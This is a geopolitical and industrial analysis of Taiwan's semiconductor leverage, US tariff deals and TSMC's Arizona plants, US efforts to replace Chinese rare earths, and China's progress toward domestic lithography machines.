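China has not invaded Taiwan, but it probably would have held back even if chips had no influence. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, describe the past peace as "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to explain it. For most of that time, China lacked the forces for a quick conquest. It also faced a much stronger American military and could hope for peaceful unification.

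The absence of war is only weak evidence that the shield deters China. Suppose the chance of an attack were 2% a year without the shield and 1% with it. The probability of 25 peaceful years would then be about 60% without the shield and 78% with it. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 56% after 25 years of peace. If China was too weak to invade for most of that time, the evidence is even weaker, because both probabilities would be close to 100%.

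Changes in China's behaviour as its dependence rises or falls would be better evidence. China's share of Taiwan's chip exports fell after 2020 and its military pressure on the island has grown, as the theory predicts. But relations had been worsening since 2016, when the Democratic Progressive Party won power in Taiwan and rejected the understanding about "one China" that Beijing considers the basis for talks, and China's forces were also becoming much stronger. Records of what Chinese leaders said to one another about chips would reveal more than either trend.

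## Taiwan's chips in its dealings with the United States

Even in peacetime, Taiwan has to bargain with the United States, which buys most of its best chips and might one day defend it. Since early 2025, the United States has used tariffs to push TSMC to move production to Arizona. Taiwan has promised large investments in return for lower tariffs and has never publicly threatened to withhold chips. But it has refused to let its newest manufacturing processes go abroad, and this refusal may give it more usable leverage than its control over the chips does.

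### Which AI chips TSMC makes, and where

TSMC makes the main AI processors that Nvidia and AMD sell, and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It names each generation of its manufacturing process after a size in nanometres, so N3 is its 3-nanometre process, though the numbers no longer match any particular feature on the chip. After N2 come A16 and A14, for 1.6 and 1.4 nanometres. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) collects TSMC's targets for Arizona, which run years behind Taiwan:

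| Process | AI chip that uses it | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | Nvidia's Blackwell | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| N3 | Nvidia's Rubin | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| N2 | AMD's MI400 series | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| A14 | None announced | 2028 (target) | No date |

The United States has little chipmaking capacity of its own to fall back on. Its share of global production across all types of chips fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

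A finished wafer still needs advanced packaging before it can become an AI processor. In its main method, CoWoS, TSMC mounts processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then fixes the assembly to a base. It does nearly all of this in Taiwan. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025, but such wafers still had to cross the Pacific for packaging. TSMC began early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and the American firm Amkor is building another nearby that it plans to open in 2028. Until those plants are running, losing access to Taiwan's plants would also delay most of the AI processors made from Arizona wafers.

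### Tariff threats and the demand for half

Donald Trump has long complained that Taiwan took America's chip industry. In January 2025 he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips, and in March TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. In April Trump announced a 32% tariff on most other Taiwanese goods, which he cut to 20% in August. That month he also threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building plants in the United States.

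In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted half of the chips America needs to come from American plants. He argued that this would improve Taiwan's security because the United States could defend the island more easily if it did not depend on Taiwan for nearly all its advanced chips. Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her team had never agreed to a 50–50 split and would not.

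The administration's target later became 40%, but it was unclear what the 40% referred to. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. Lutnick has also spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain, which would mean relocating much of an industry of more than 300 companies. In February 2026, Taiwan called a shift of that size "impossible".

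The chip tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much milder than the tariffs that had been threatened. It charges 25% on a narrow range of advanced processors and exempts those going to American data centres (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In the first half of 2026 the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units from all countries and collected the duty on almost none of them (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the exemption, but had published nothing by late August. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Google estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year.

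This exemption is the best evidence that dependence on Taiwan restrains the United States. An administration that wanted to tax foreign chips chose not to tax the ones American AI developers needed most. Taiwan didn't have to threaten anything, because American buyers had their own reasons to object. But this dependence deters only measures that would hurt those buyers, so it wouldn't deter a tariff on Taiwanese machine tools or orchids.

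### The January 2026 agreement

On 15 January 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum on trade and investment through the unofficial offices that handle their relations. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted that they did not release its text, so the terms come from official summaries. A second agreement followed in February. Between them, Taiwan made these promises:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Lutnick said this included $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025.
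- Taiwan's government will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees so that more of its companies can borrow to build in the United States. It would have to pay only if borrowers defaulted.
- Taiwan will remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers and accept cars built to American safety standards.
- It will arrange purchases of about $85 billion of American fuel, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029, by the figures in USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

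In exchange, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, as the Washington Examiner's *Taiwan pledges $250 billion in US chipmaking trade deal* reports. It also promised that under any future chip tariff, a Taiwanese company building an American plant could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the duty, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is finished.

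Suppose a company builds a plant that can process 100,000 wafers a year. During construction it can import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free. After the plant opens it can import 150,000 duty-free and make 100,000 in America, for the same total of 250,000. The American plant then accounts for 40% of the total, which matches the administration's more modest target. A company that wants to supply all its American customers without paying the tariff therefore has to make about 40% of their chips in the United States. Taiwan's companies can decide for themselves whether to do that or pay the tariff.

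Taiwan had less success with the general tariff. Soon after the February agreement, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Taiwan had just made concessions to ease. *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅* (Ying, 2026) reports that the administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. In July the administration imposed a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods. Cheng said this rate was not final because a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity was still under way, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

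American officials reported the results of that investigation on 25 November. They proposed a 15% rate for Taiwan that would not be added to ordinary duties or July's tariff, according to Kuo (2026), in *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*. The United States is to set the final rate in early 2027. If the proposal stands, Taiwan will have kept the rate it negotiated even though the original tariff had no legal basis. But Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Switzerland would face the same 15% rate, so making the leader's chips has not earned Taiwan a better general rate than other allies and partners. July's tariff, however, was slightly lower for Taiwan than the 12.5% for Japan and South Korea.

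### The rule that keeps the newest processes at home

Taiwan lets its chipmakers use a process abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the newest process at home. Neither American summary of the agreements mentions this restriction, which is the one that matters most to Taiwan's position. Taiwanese officials call it "N-2", and the previous version required a gap of one generation. Taiwan's legislature strengthened the rule's legal basis in 2025 by amending the industrial innovation law, which lets the government refuse large overseas investments on national security grounds.

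So far the rule has probably done the United States very little harm. TSMC will start N3 production in Arizona almost five years after it did so in Taiwan, mainly because the plant took that long to build and equip. The company also has its own reasons to start each new process in Taiwan, where its research engineers can work beside the production lines to fix early problems.

The rule may matter more by the end of the decade, when TSMC plans to be using both N2 and A16 at its third Arizona plant. If A14 begins in Taiwan in 2028 as planned, A16 will be only one step behind it. To allow A16 in Arizona, Taiwan would need to have an even newer process in production, define "generation" loosely, or make an exception. It could ask the United States for something in return, much as researchers at Bruegel suggest Europe should do for Dutch cooperation on export controls. Refusing permission would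 be far less provocative than a cutoff because it would not take chips away from American customers.

### Export controls on South Africa and on Chinese firms

Taiwan has already tried using chips against a weaker country. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital, and in 2025 downgraded it to a trade office. On 23 September Taiwan announced that companies would soon need government approval to export 47 chip-related products to South Africa. Two days later it suspended the plan, saying South Africa had asked for talks.

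The restrictions never took effect, so the episode shows only what announcing them could achieve. Taiwan got an offer to talk, but no public promise to restore the office's status. South Africa is a small market for Taiwanese chips and has no say in Taiwan's defence, which made it relatively safe for Taiwan to threaten. But South Africa could respond by restricting exports of palladium and related metals, which chipmakers use. Its foreign ministry pointed out that the country is a major supplier of them.

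A few months earlier, in June 2025, Taiwan had used its controls in a way that suited the United States. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies cannot supply with controlled goods without a licence. The update covered 601 organisations in several countries, including Russia and Iran. American rules had already forced TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips in 2020, but the listing also covers Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment. Taiwan also had reason to make amends after researchers in 2024 found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently because another Chinese company had ordered it on Huawei's behalf.

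### Why Taiwan can't easily do the same to Washington

The United States is Taiwan's main source of weapons and the only country likely to fight a major war on its behalf, though no treaty obliges it to. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to making defensive arms available but leaves the decision to intervene to the president and Congress. Washington could therefore respond to a chip cutoff by delaying arms deliveries or by sounding less certain about defending Taiwan. Either could encourage China, and the harm to Taiwan might last long after chip exports resumed.

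Taiwan's trade losses would also be heavy. Kuo quotes the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, as saying that chips and electronics make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. Without orders from Nvidia, Apple and AMD, TSMC could not fill its newest plants or easily pay for the next ones. Its factories also use American tools and software, so the United States could use the foreign direct product rule against TSMC, as it could against ASML. Of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, Taiwan meets only the one about substitution. A cutoff might cost the United States more in dollars, but Taiwan's economy is much smaller and could not safely withstand the retaliation.

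Taiwan's reliability as a chip supplier is also part of why many Americans consider it worth defending. A threat to withhold chips would support Lutnick's argument that no country should depend on plants so far away, and it would give Congress a reason to pay for American replacements even at a high cost.

### When the United States could do without Taiwan

TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. The Commerce Department credited the January agreement in an announcement published by NIST, the federal standards agency. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the same announcement that the money was meant to meet strong demand from American customers. Both probably contributed, since the tariff allowances reward building in America and TSMC is short of capacity everywhere. The plan now covers 12 facilities. According to Fortune (2026), four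 of them are new plants for processes at 2 nanometres and below.

Only one of these plants was making chips in December 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it already contributes to TSMC's profits, which suggests that higher American costs do not rule out profitable production. The plant is supplying Apple with about 100 million chips in 2026, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). These may go into fewer than 100 million devices, since one device can contain several chips, and Apple has not revealed what share of its supply they represent. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. It has begun preparing the site for the fourth and broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026.

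In April 2025 Wei said that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the $165 billion plan was complete, which allows a rough estimate of when Taiwan becomes dispensable. If American companies need about three-quarters of that capacity, in line with their share of TSMC's sales, Arizona could meet 40% of their demand. The 30% would come mainly from four plants, since the first two use older processes. If the four additional plants doubled Arizona's capacity and capacity elsewhere stayed the same, Arizona would have 60 units out of 130, or 46% of the total. That would meet about 60% of American demand, or less once TSMC's current expansion in Taiwan is counted.

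The first Arizona plant took under four years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will have taken nearly five. At that pace, the fifth would open around 2031 and the last in the mid-2030s, so the United States probably cannot replace most of its leading-edge supply from Taiwan before then. Intel and Samsung are also building advanced plants in America and could shorten the wait, but customers that switch to them have to redesign their chips for a different process.

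AI developers could manage sooner if the government gave them priority over phone and laptop makers. With N3 production and local packaging running, American plants might be able to sustain a reduced supply of AI processors from about 2029 or 2030. They would still rely on TSMC's laboratories in Taiwan for each new generation of chips. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona plants could keep making their existing chips for some time but would begin to fall behind.

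### Do the Arizona plants weaken Taiwan or protect it?

In an essay for Ketagalan Media, a Taiwan-focused publication, the aerospace engineer Tang Meng Kit argues that Taiwan's leverage will fade as chip production spreads. He compares Taiwan's chips to the cotton of the American South. In 1861 the Confederacy grew about three-quarters of the world's supply and held back exports to try to force Britain and France to intervene in the Civil War. Mills in Lancashire closed and many workers lost their jobs. But Britain had stockpiles, later bought more cotton from Egypt and India, and never joined the war. Tang accepts that chips are much harder to replace than cotton and that Taiwan is not withholding anything. He expects Taiwan's importance to decline gradually as overseas plants train local workers and attract suppliers.

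A Stimson Center analysis argues the opposite, that joint work on AI chips and the enormous sums companies in both countries are investing could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's. The AI race is under way while the United States still has to get most of its chips from the island. In January 2026 the two governments issued a joint statement supporting the Pax Silica group, though Taiwan had not become a full signatory by April.

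Events up to December 2026 can't settle whether Tang's prediction is right, because Arizona's output is still too small to reduce US dependence on Taiwan by much. They do show that this dependence can lead the United States to put pressure on Taiwan, as well as restrain it from doing so. The United States made its most aggressive demands because it had almost no alternative to Taiwan's chips.

Some evidence, such as the duty-free allowances and the lower tariff in July, points to closer trade ties, but there is much less evidence of closer security ties. Neither government fact sheet lists a new American commitment to defend Taiwan, and the Stimson Center acknowledges that the forceful campaign to move production has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. The new investment did not end the threats either. In September 2026, two months after TSMC raised its commitment to $265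 billion, Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

The December groundbreaking suggests a narrower bond. Trump told the audience there that TSMC's investment had reached $365 billion, but the company later said the figure was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Trump clearly values the plants as a political achievement, which may get TSMC a friendly hearing in Washington. But that gives him a stake in a company's factories in Phoenix, which he could protect without defending Taiwan. The plants also put more of TSMC's property within reach of American law, so future administrations will have more ways to put pressure on the company.

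Tang's view therefore looks stronger for the 2030s, when the United States may have enough capacity to get through a cutoff. Until then, Taiwan can still trade access to newer processes for clear security commitments, which it did not get in January. Tang suggests that allies should link the spread of chip production to such commitments. Taiwan would do better to ask for them before it approves the A16 process for Arizona than after the plants are running.

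## How long substitution takes: American minerals and Chinese lithography

The United States and China are each spending heavily to escape a chokepoint that the other country or its allies control. The US government is paying for refineries and magnet plants to replace Chinese rare earths. China makes advanced chips with older lithography machines while it tries to build its own machines. By late 2026 the United States had a substantial supply of light rare earths but very few heavy ones and hardly any magnets. China was producing AI chips but was probably more than ten years from mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines.

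### The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials

MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, is America's only rare-earth miner (Lazenby 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*). In July 2025, three months after China began requiring export licenses for heavy rare earths, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and lend it $150 million. Those shares, together with rights to buy more, could give the government about 15% of the company.

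The Pentagon also promised MP a ten-year price floor of $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium oxide (NdPr), the main raw material for magnets. If MP sells at a market price of $70, the government pays it the other $40. If the price is above $110, the government will eventually take a share of the excess.

The payments began in October 2025 (MP Materials, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026 they were $42.3 million, nearly a third of the company's combined revenue and price-floor income (MP Materials, 2026). They shrink as the market price rises. For the fourth quarter, the company expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 a kilogram and to receive about $8 a kilogram, or about $8 million, from the government (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

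A separate purchase guarantee covers magnets. MP is building a large magnet plant called 10X in Northlake, Texas. For ten years after the plant opens, the Pentagon will ensure that military or commercial customers buy all the magnets it makes. The Pentagon has also guaranteed the plant a minimum profit. Without the purchase guarantee, investors would worry that cheap Chinese magnets could leave the plant without customers. The guarantee may cost the government little, since MP's chief executive says customers have already contracted for all of the plant's planned output.

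### Planned and actual output

| Product | Plan | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NdPr oxide (light) | About 6,000 tonnes a year | 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter |
| Dysprosium and terbium (heavy) | About 200 tonnes a year | First separation equipment running, commercial production due by the end of the year |
| Samarium and gadolinium | First production in early 2028 | Not yet in production |
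| Magnets | About 10,000 tonnes a year, once 10X is complete | First sales, to General Motors, due by the end of the year |

Substitution has gone well for light rare earths. MP Materials (2026) reported producing 2,599 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, and its production in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 4,000 tonnes a year. Magnets are roughly 30% rare earth by weight, so 4,000 tonnes of oxide could make about 11,000 tonnes of magnets, before losses in manufacturing. The United States bought roughly 7,000 tonnes of magnets directly from China in 2024, though it imported many more inside motors and electronics.

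Magnet production is years behind oxide production. MP mined about 13% of the world's rare earths in 2025, but its first magnets did not pass customers' tests until late 2026. The company expects modest sales until the second half of 2027, when it also begins supplying Apple. Carmakers will first use up their existing stocks, then approve the new magnets for one model or factory at a time. The 10X plant should start commissioning in late 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's late-2025 forecast that the United States could break China's hold within two years therefore looks too optimistic for magnets.

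Heavy rare earths are a more basic problem because Mountain Pass contains very little of them. MP's concentrate held 50,692 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2025. If its ore matches Sanderson's average composition for bastnaesite, that included only about 15 tonnes of dysprosium and 8 of terbium. The separation plant MP has built is meant to produce about 200 tonnes a year, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025).

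MP can make up some of the difference from its stockpile, which still holds several hundred tonnes of heavy concentrate after MP sold part of it to another customer in the third quarter. In the long run it will need ore from other suppliers, and Bloomberg says the plant could process it. If a car-motor magnet contains 3% heavy rare earths, 200 tonnes of oxide would be enough for nearly 6,000 tonnes of magnets, and the 23 tonnes from Mountain Pass for less than 700 tonnes.

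Other countries will have to supply most of that ore. Camba lists mines and refineries under development in Australia, Canada and Norway, including a Canadian plant for samarium and gadolinium. But many of these projects are mainly for light rare earths, and few will be finished before the end of the decade.

### Project Vault, Pax Silica and the minor metals

In February 2026 the Trump administration launched Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, is to provide up to $10 billion, and private investors about $1.7 billion. Companies that join commit to buying certain materials at a set price and pay for storage. They can draw on the stockpile if they replace what they take, and can use more of it in a serious disruption. The armed forces have a separate reserve, which Camba says could sustain some defence production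 for several months.

A stockpile suits shortages like the one that stopped car factories in 2025, because it is useful as soon as it is full. But the government still has to buy most heavy rare earths from China or from traders who hold Chinese metal. China can refuse to license these purchases, and buying during a shortage raises prices for everyone else. A stockpile of oxide would not have kept Ford's Chicago plant open, because the plant had run out of finished magnets.

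Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, coordinates governments on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. The partnership does not store materials and its declaration is not binding, so its effect depends on what each government funds. New commitments by the US International Development Finance Corporation, which can finance mines and refineries in allied countries, fell from nearly $12 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $3.5 billion in 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) blames the fall on staff shortages and the administration's cost-cutting campaign.

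Replacing Chinese gallium should be quicker, since producers can add recovery equipment to existing alumina refineries. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a plan by Alcoa and Sojitz to recover 100 tonnes a year in Western Australia, about five times the gallium metal that American manufacturers use. The Pentagon is also supporting plans to recover up to 50 tonnes a year at a refinery in Louisiana. One or two successful plants would be enough to end American dependence on Chinese gallium, provided they can get the recovery resin and stay in business if China lowers its prices. Germanium will take longer, because a planned Korea Zinc smelter in Tennessee, which would recover both metals, is not due to open until 2029.

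### What slows the American effort

Rare-earth separation takes a long time to master because neighbouring elements are chemically almost identical. A refinery dissolves the concentrate in acid and mixes it with an oily solvent, which takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. One pass barely separates them, so the liquids go through a long series of tanks. If each tank raised the ratio of one element to its neighbour by half, a mixture of equal parts would need about 17 tanks to reach 99.9% purity. Real plants need hundreds of stages because they have to separate many elements and recover most of each.

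A fault in one tank also affects the tanks after it. MP's chief operating officer, Michael Rosenthal, warned in November that the effects of minor disruptions can last several weeks. Operators learn to prevent these disruptions mainly by running a plant, and for decades most of that experience has been in China. Sanderson says companies elsewhere have also lost expertise in making alloys, preparing powders and sintering (heating pressed powder until it forms a solid magnet).

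To protect this advantage, China has restricted exports of rare-earth processing technology since at least 2002. The rules it suspended after the Busan truce would also have barred its citizens from helping foreign projects without permission. In June 2026 it blacklisted MP and USA Rare Earth, which may also deter some foreign equipment suppliers.

Low prices are another threat. China can push prices down without breaking any trade agreement by raising its production quotas, as it did in 2023 and 2024. It has kept its quotas secret since 2025, so foreign investors cannot easily tell whether prices will fall again. The Pentagon's price floor protects MP from such a fall. If the price fell to $60 a kilogram while MP was selling 6,000 tonnes a year, the government would owe it $300 million a year, which the United States can afford. But a refinery without such a contract could still go bankrupt,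 as Molycorp did. Sanderson notes that the guarantee uses a price published by a Beijing company, Asian Metal, so the American government's bill depends partly on a Chinese source.

### What can speed it up

Some measures work faster than new mines. MP used to send much of its concentrate to China for refining, and American ore still made up 24% of China's imports of rare-earth raw materials in the first ten months of 2025. MP stopped these exports that year and kept the concentrate for its own refinery. This increased American supply without new mining and reduced China's supply of ore.

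Recycling can recover rare earths from old electronics and factory waste, and MP plans to use them in Apple's magnets. It makes heavy rare earths much easier to obtain, since old magnets contain far more dysprosium than Californian ore does. But a country can only recycle the magnets it collects, and those in electric cars will stay in use for years.

Manufacturers can also use less dysprosium. It is most useful near the boundaries between the crystals that make up a magnet. A factory can coat a finished magnet with dysprosium and heat it so that the metal spreads along those boundaries, rather than mixing it through the whole alloy. Chinese companies are also using less, because their own supply depends on Myanmar. Sanderson cautions that the change will take time and that some uses may physically require a minimum amount.

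### How China makes AI chips without EUV

China's workaround began with DUV machines it had already bought. By exposing the same layer several times, Chinese plants can use these machines to make chips that elsewhere would require EUV. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, has used its newest process, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. But based on an examination of that chip, TechInsights expects low yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) if SMIC uses the process for data-centre AI chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026).

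Size explains why a process can be good enough for phones and poor for AI. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

$$Y=e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Take a phone chip of 1 square centimetre and an AI processor of 6. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of the phone chips and 55% of the AI processors work. Extra exposures give defects more chances to appear. If they raise *D* to 0.3, the phone chip's yield drops to 74%, which a manufacturer might accept, but the AI processor's drops to 17%. Designers can rescue some faulty processors by switching off the damaged parts, so actual losses may be smaller.

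China can tolerate these costs because it would otherwise have fewer AI chips. Huawei links many weaker processors together and uses more electricity to run them. This has given China a working AI industry, though Huawei still produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. SMIC is also much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025.

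The workaround leaves China dependent on ASML because it relies mostly on ASML's DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese state-owned company, has begun making immersion DUV machines. The company delivered its first five in 2026, and chip plants are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans to build about 20 more in 2027. Even if all 25 work, they would equal less than a tenth of the immersion DUV machines already in Chinese plants.

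These machines are for 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations older than the 7-nanometre chips China needs for AI. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines to be making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. Analysts at the bank UBS think China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The forecasts are compatible, because building many machines is easier than getting them to align several exposures accurately enough for 7-nanometre chips.

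### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 that fills almost an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, built it partly from components of older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). About 100 recent graduates take foreign components apart to learn how to copy them. The machine produces EUV light, but as of September 2026 there were no reports that it had made a working chip.

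An EUV light source is only one part of a useful lithography machine. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a source that it says uses 90% Chinese components. Its power is 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's first machines for mass production had sources of about 250 watts. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a plant would finish far fewer wafers. The optics may be harder still, since Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that China has struggled to match Zeiss's mirrors.

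The predicted dates vary partly because they refer to different achievements:

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| UBS | An EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips | 2037–2044 |

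The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, based its dates on ASML's history. TSMC began 5-nanometre production 23 years after the American research consortium started in 1997. The same interval gives 2038 if counted from 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, and 2044 if counted from 2021, when serious development began. The group also compared the Chinese prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before mass production. Counting from 2025, that gives 2037 to 2039.

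This method relies on a single company, ASML, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. China knows the approach works, and it can skip failures such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin. It also has stronger financial support. But ASML could call on the world's best optics and laser makers, and it improved its machines together with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience. AI might speed up the research, but lithography still takes extensive physical testing. Mass production would be surprising before 2030 but not in the mid-2030s.

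China's announcements of new lithography machines are a poor guide to its progress, and regular use in SMIC's factories would be much better evidence. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggests that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He has yet to hear of anyone using a DUV machine that China announced several years ago in mass production. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody confirmed a claim that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026.

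### What sets the pace

Money helps most when engineers already know what to build. Camba cites the American synthetic-rubber programme of the 1940s, which the government began after Japan seized most of the world's natural-rubber plantations. Within about three years, factories were meeting most of the country's needs. Chemists already knew how to make the rubber, and wartime buyers accepted worse tyres. Similarly, a few hundred million dollars and a price floor have quickly bought useful output of light rare earths. China's main semiconductor fund has $48 billion for its third phase, with lithography among its targets, but it cannot simply pay a factory to make Zeiss-quality mirrors.

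Much of the missing expertise is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. In a 2021 survey by CSET, an American research centre, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, with about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. Sources in the Shenzhen project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Recruitment is therefore an effective way for both the United States and China to shorten the delay, which also explains why China limits what its rare-earth engineers may do abroad.

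The two efforts differ even more clearly in the number of suppliers they need. A magnet requires a mine, a separation plant, a metal maker and a magnet factory. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, has 5,100 suppliers. China can replace many suppliers at the same time, but the slowest replacement can hold up the whole machine. Even a perfect Chinese lithography machine would need photoresist, and *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supply under 1% of the type that immersion machines use.

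Buyers who accept poorer quality can switch sooner. China's AI developers have done so with Huawei's processors, and a maker of fans or loudspeakers can manage with a weaker magnet. Jet-engine makers cannot accept a worse yttrium coating so easily, and chipmakers are reluctant to risk expensive wafers on an unproven machine. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, has sold almost none of its 90-nanometre DUV machines, whose prototype dates from 2011.

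Advance warning of supply restrictions helps a target only if it acts on the warning. Chinese chipmakers expected restrictions and bought most of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes them as "aggressively acquiring" machines that only some Chinese companies were barred from buying. Those machines now support most of China's AI-chip production. The United States had warnings in 2010, when Japan lost its supply of Chinese rare earths, and in 2023, when China restricted gallium exports. But it still had no commercial production of dysprosium in April 2025, because Chinese supplies were cheap and kept arriving.

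### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Both efforts give some support to the view that using a chokepoint destroys it. The Pentagon made its deal with MP three months after China began licensing heavy rare earths. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that China's EUV prototype shows controls can accelerate self-reliance instead of preventing it. Chinese chipmakers have also switched to domestic suppliers for other equipment. YMTC, a memory maker that once bought about half of its tools from American companies, is now building plants with mostly Chinese equipment, according to TrendForce.

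Controls probably sped up China's lithography effort, but they did not start it. China founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines and made EUV a goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked ASML's EUV sale to China. If the AI Futures Project is right, ASML's EUV chokepoint will last 18 to 25 years from its first use against China, long enough to affect several generations of AI. The holder of a chokepoint might reasonably accept losing its monopoly in 20 years in return for such a delay, but not for a few months' disruption.

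Rare earths are a stronger test, because China has used them as leverage more than once. In 2024, fourteen years after it halted shipments to Japan, China still refined about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and had a larger share of magnet production than before. The short halt did not end the chokepoint. Prices fell again, Molycorp failed, and most buyers outside Japan went back to Chinese suppliers. The record supports a modified claim that a chokepoint weakens if buyers expect supply to stay unreliable and someone pays for an alternative after prices fall.

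The case for limited, reversible use of a chokepoint is that it gives most buyers little reason to change supplier. Freymann (2025), in *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold*, describes modern coercion as targeted pressure in small, obscure markets rather than a dramatic embargo. A few companies suffer, and others worry that they will be next. Since April 2025 China has sold more magnets abroad than before while keeping a licensing system that lets it refuse particular customers.

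Even limited use of a chokepoint encourages other producers, because prices rise most for whatever the holder restricts. Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, the elements over which China has the strongest control, now cost far more outside China than inside, which makes them more profitable for others to produce. MP is starting with dysprosium and terbium at Mountain Pass even though its ore contains little of them. But Rosenthal does not expect the unusually high prices to last, and a company that builds a plant relying on them could be ruined if China relaxes its licensing.

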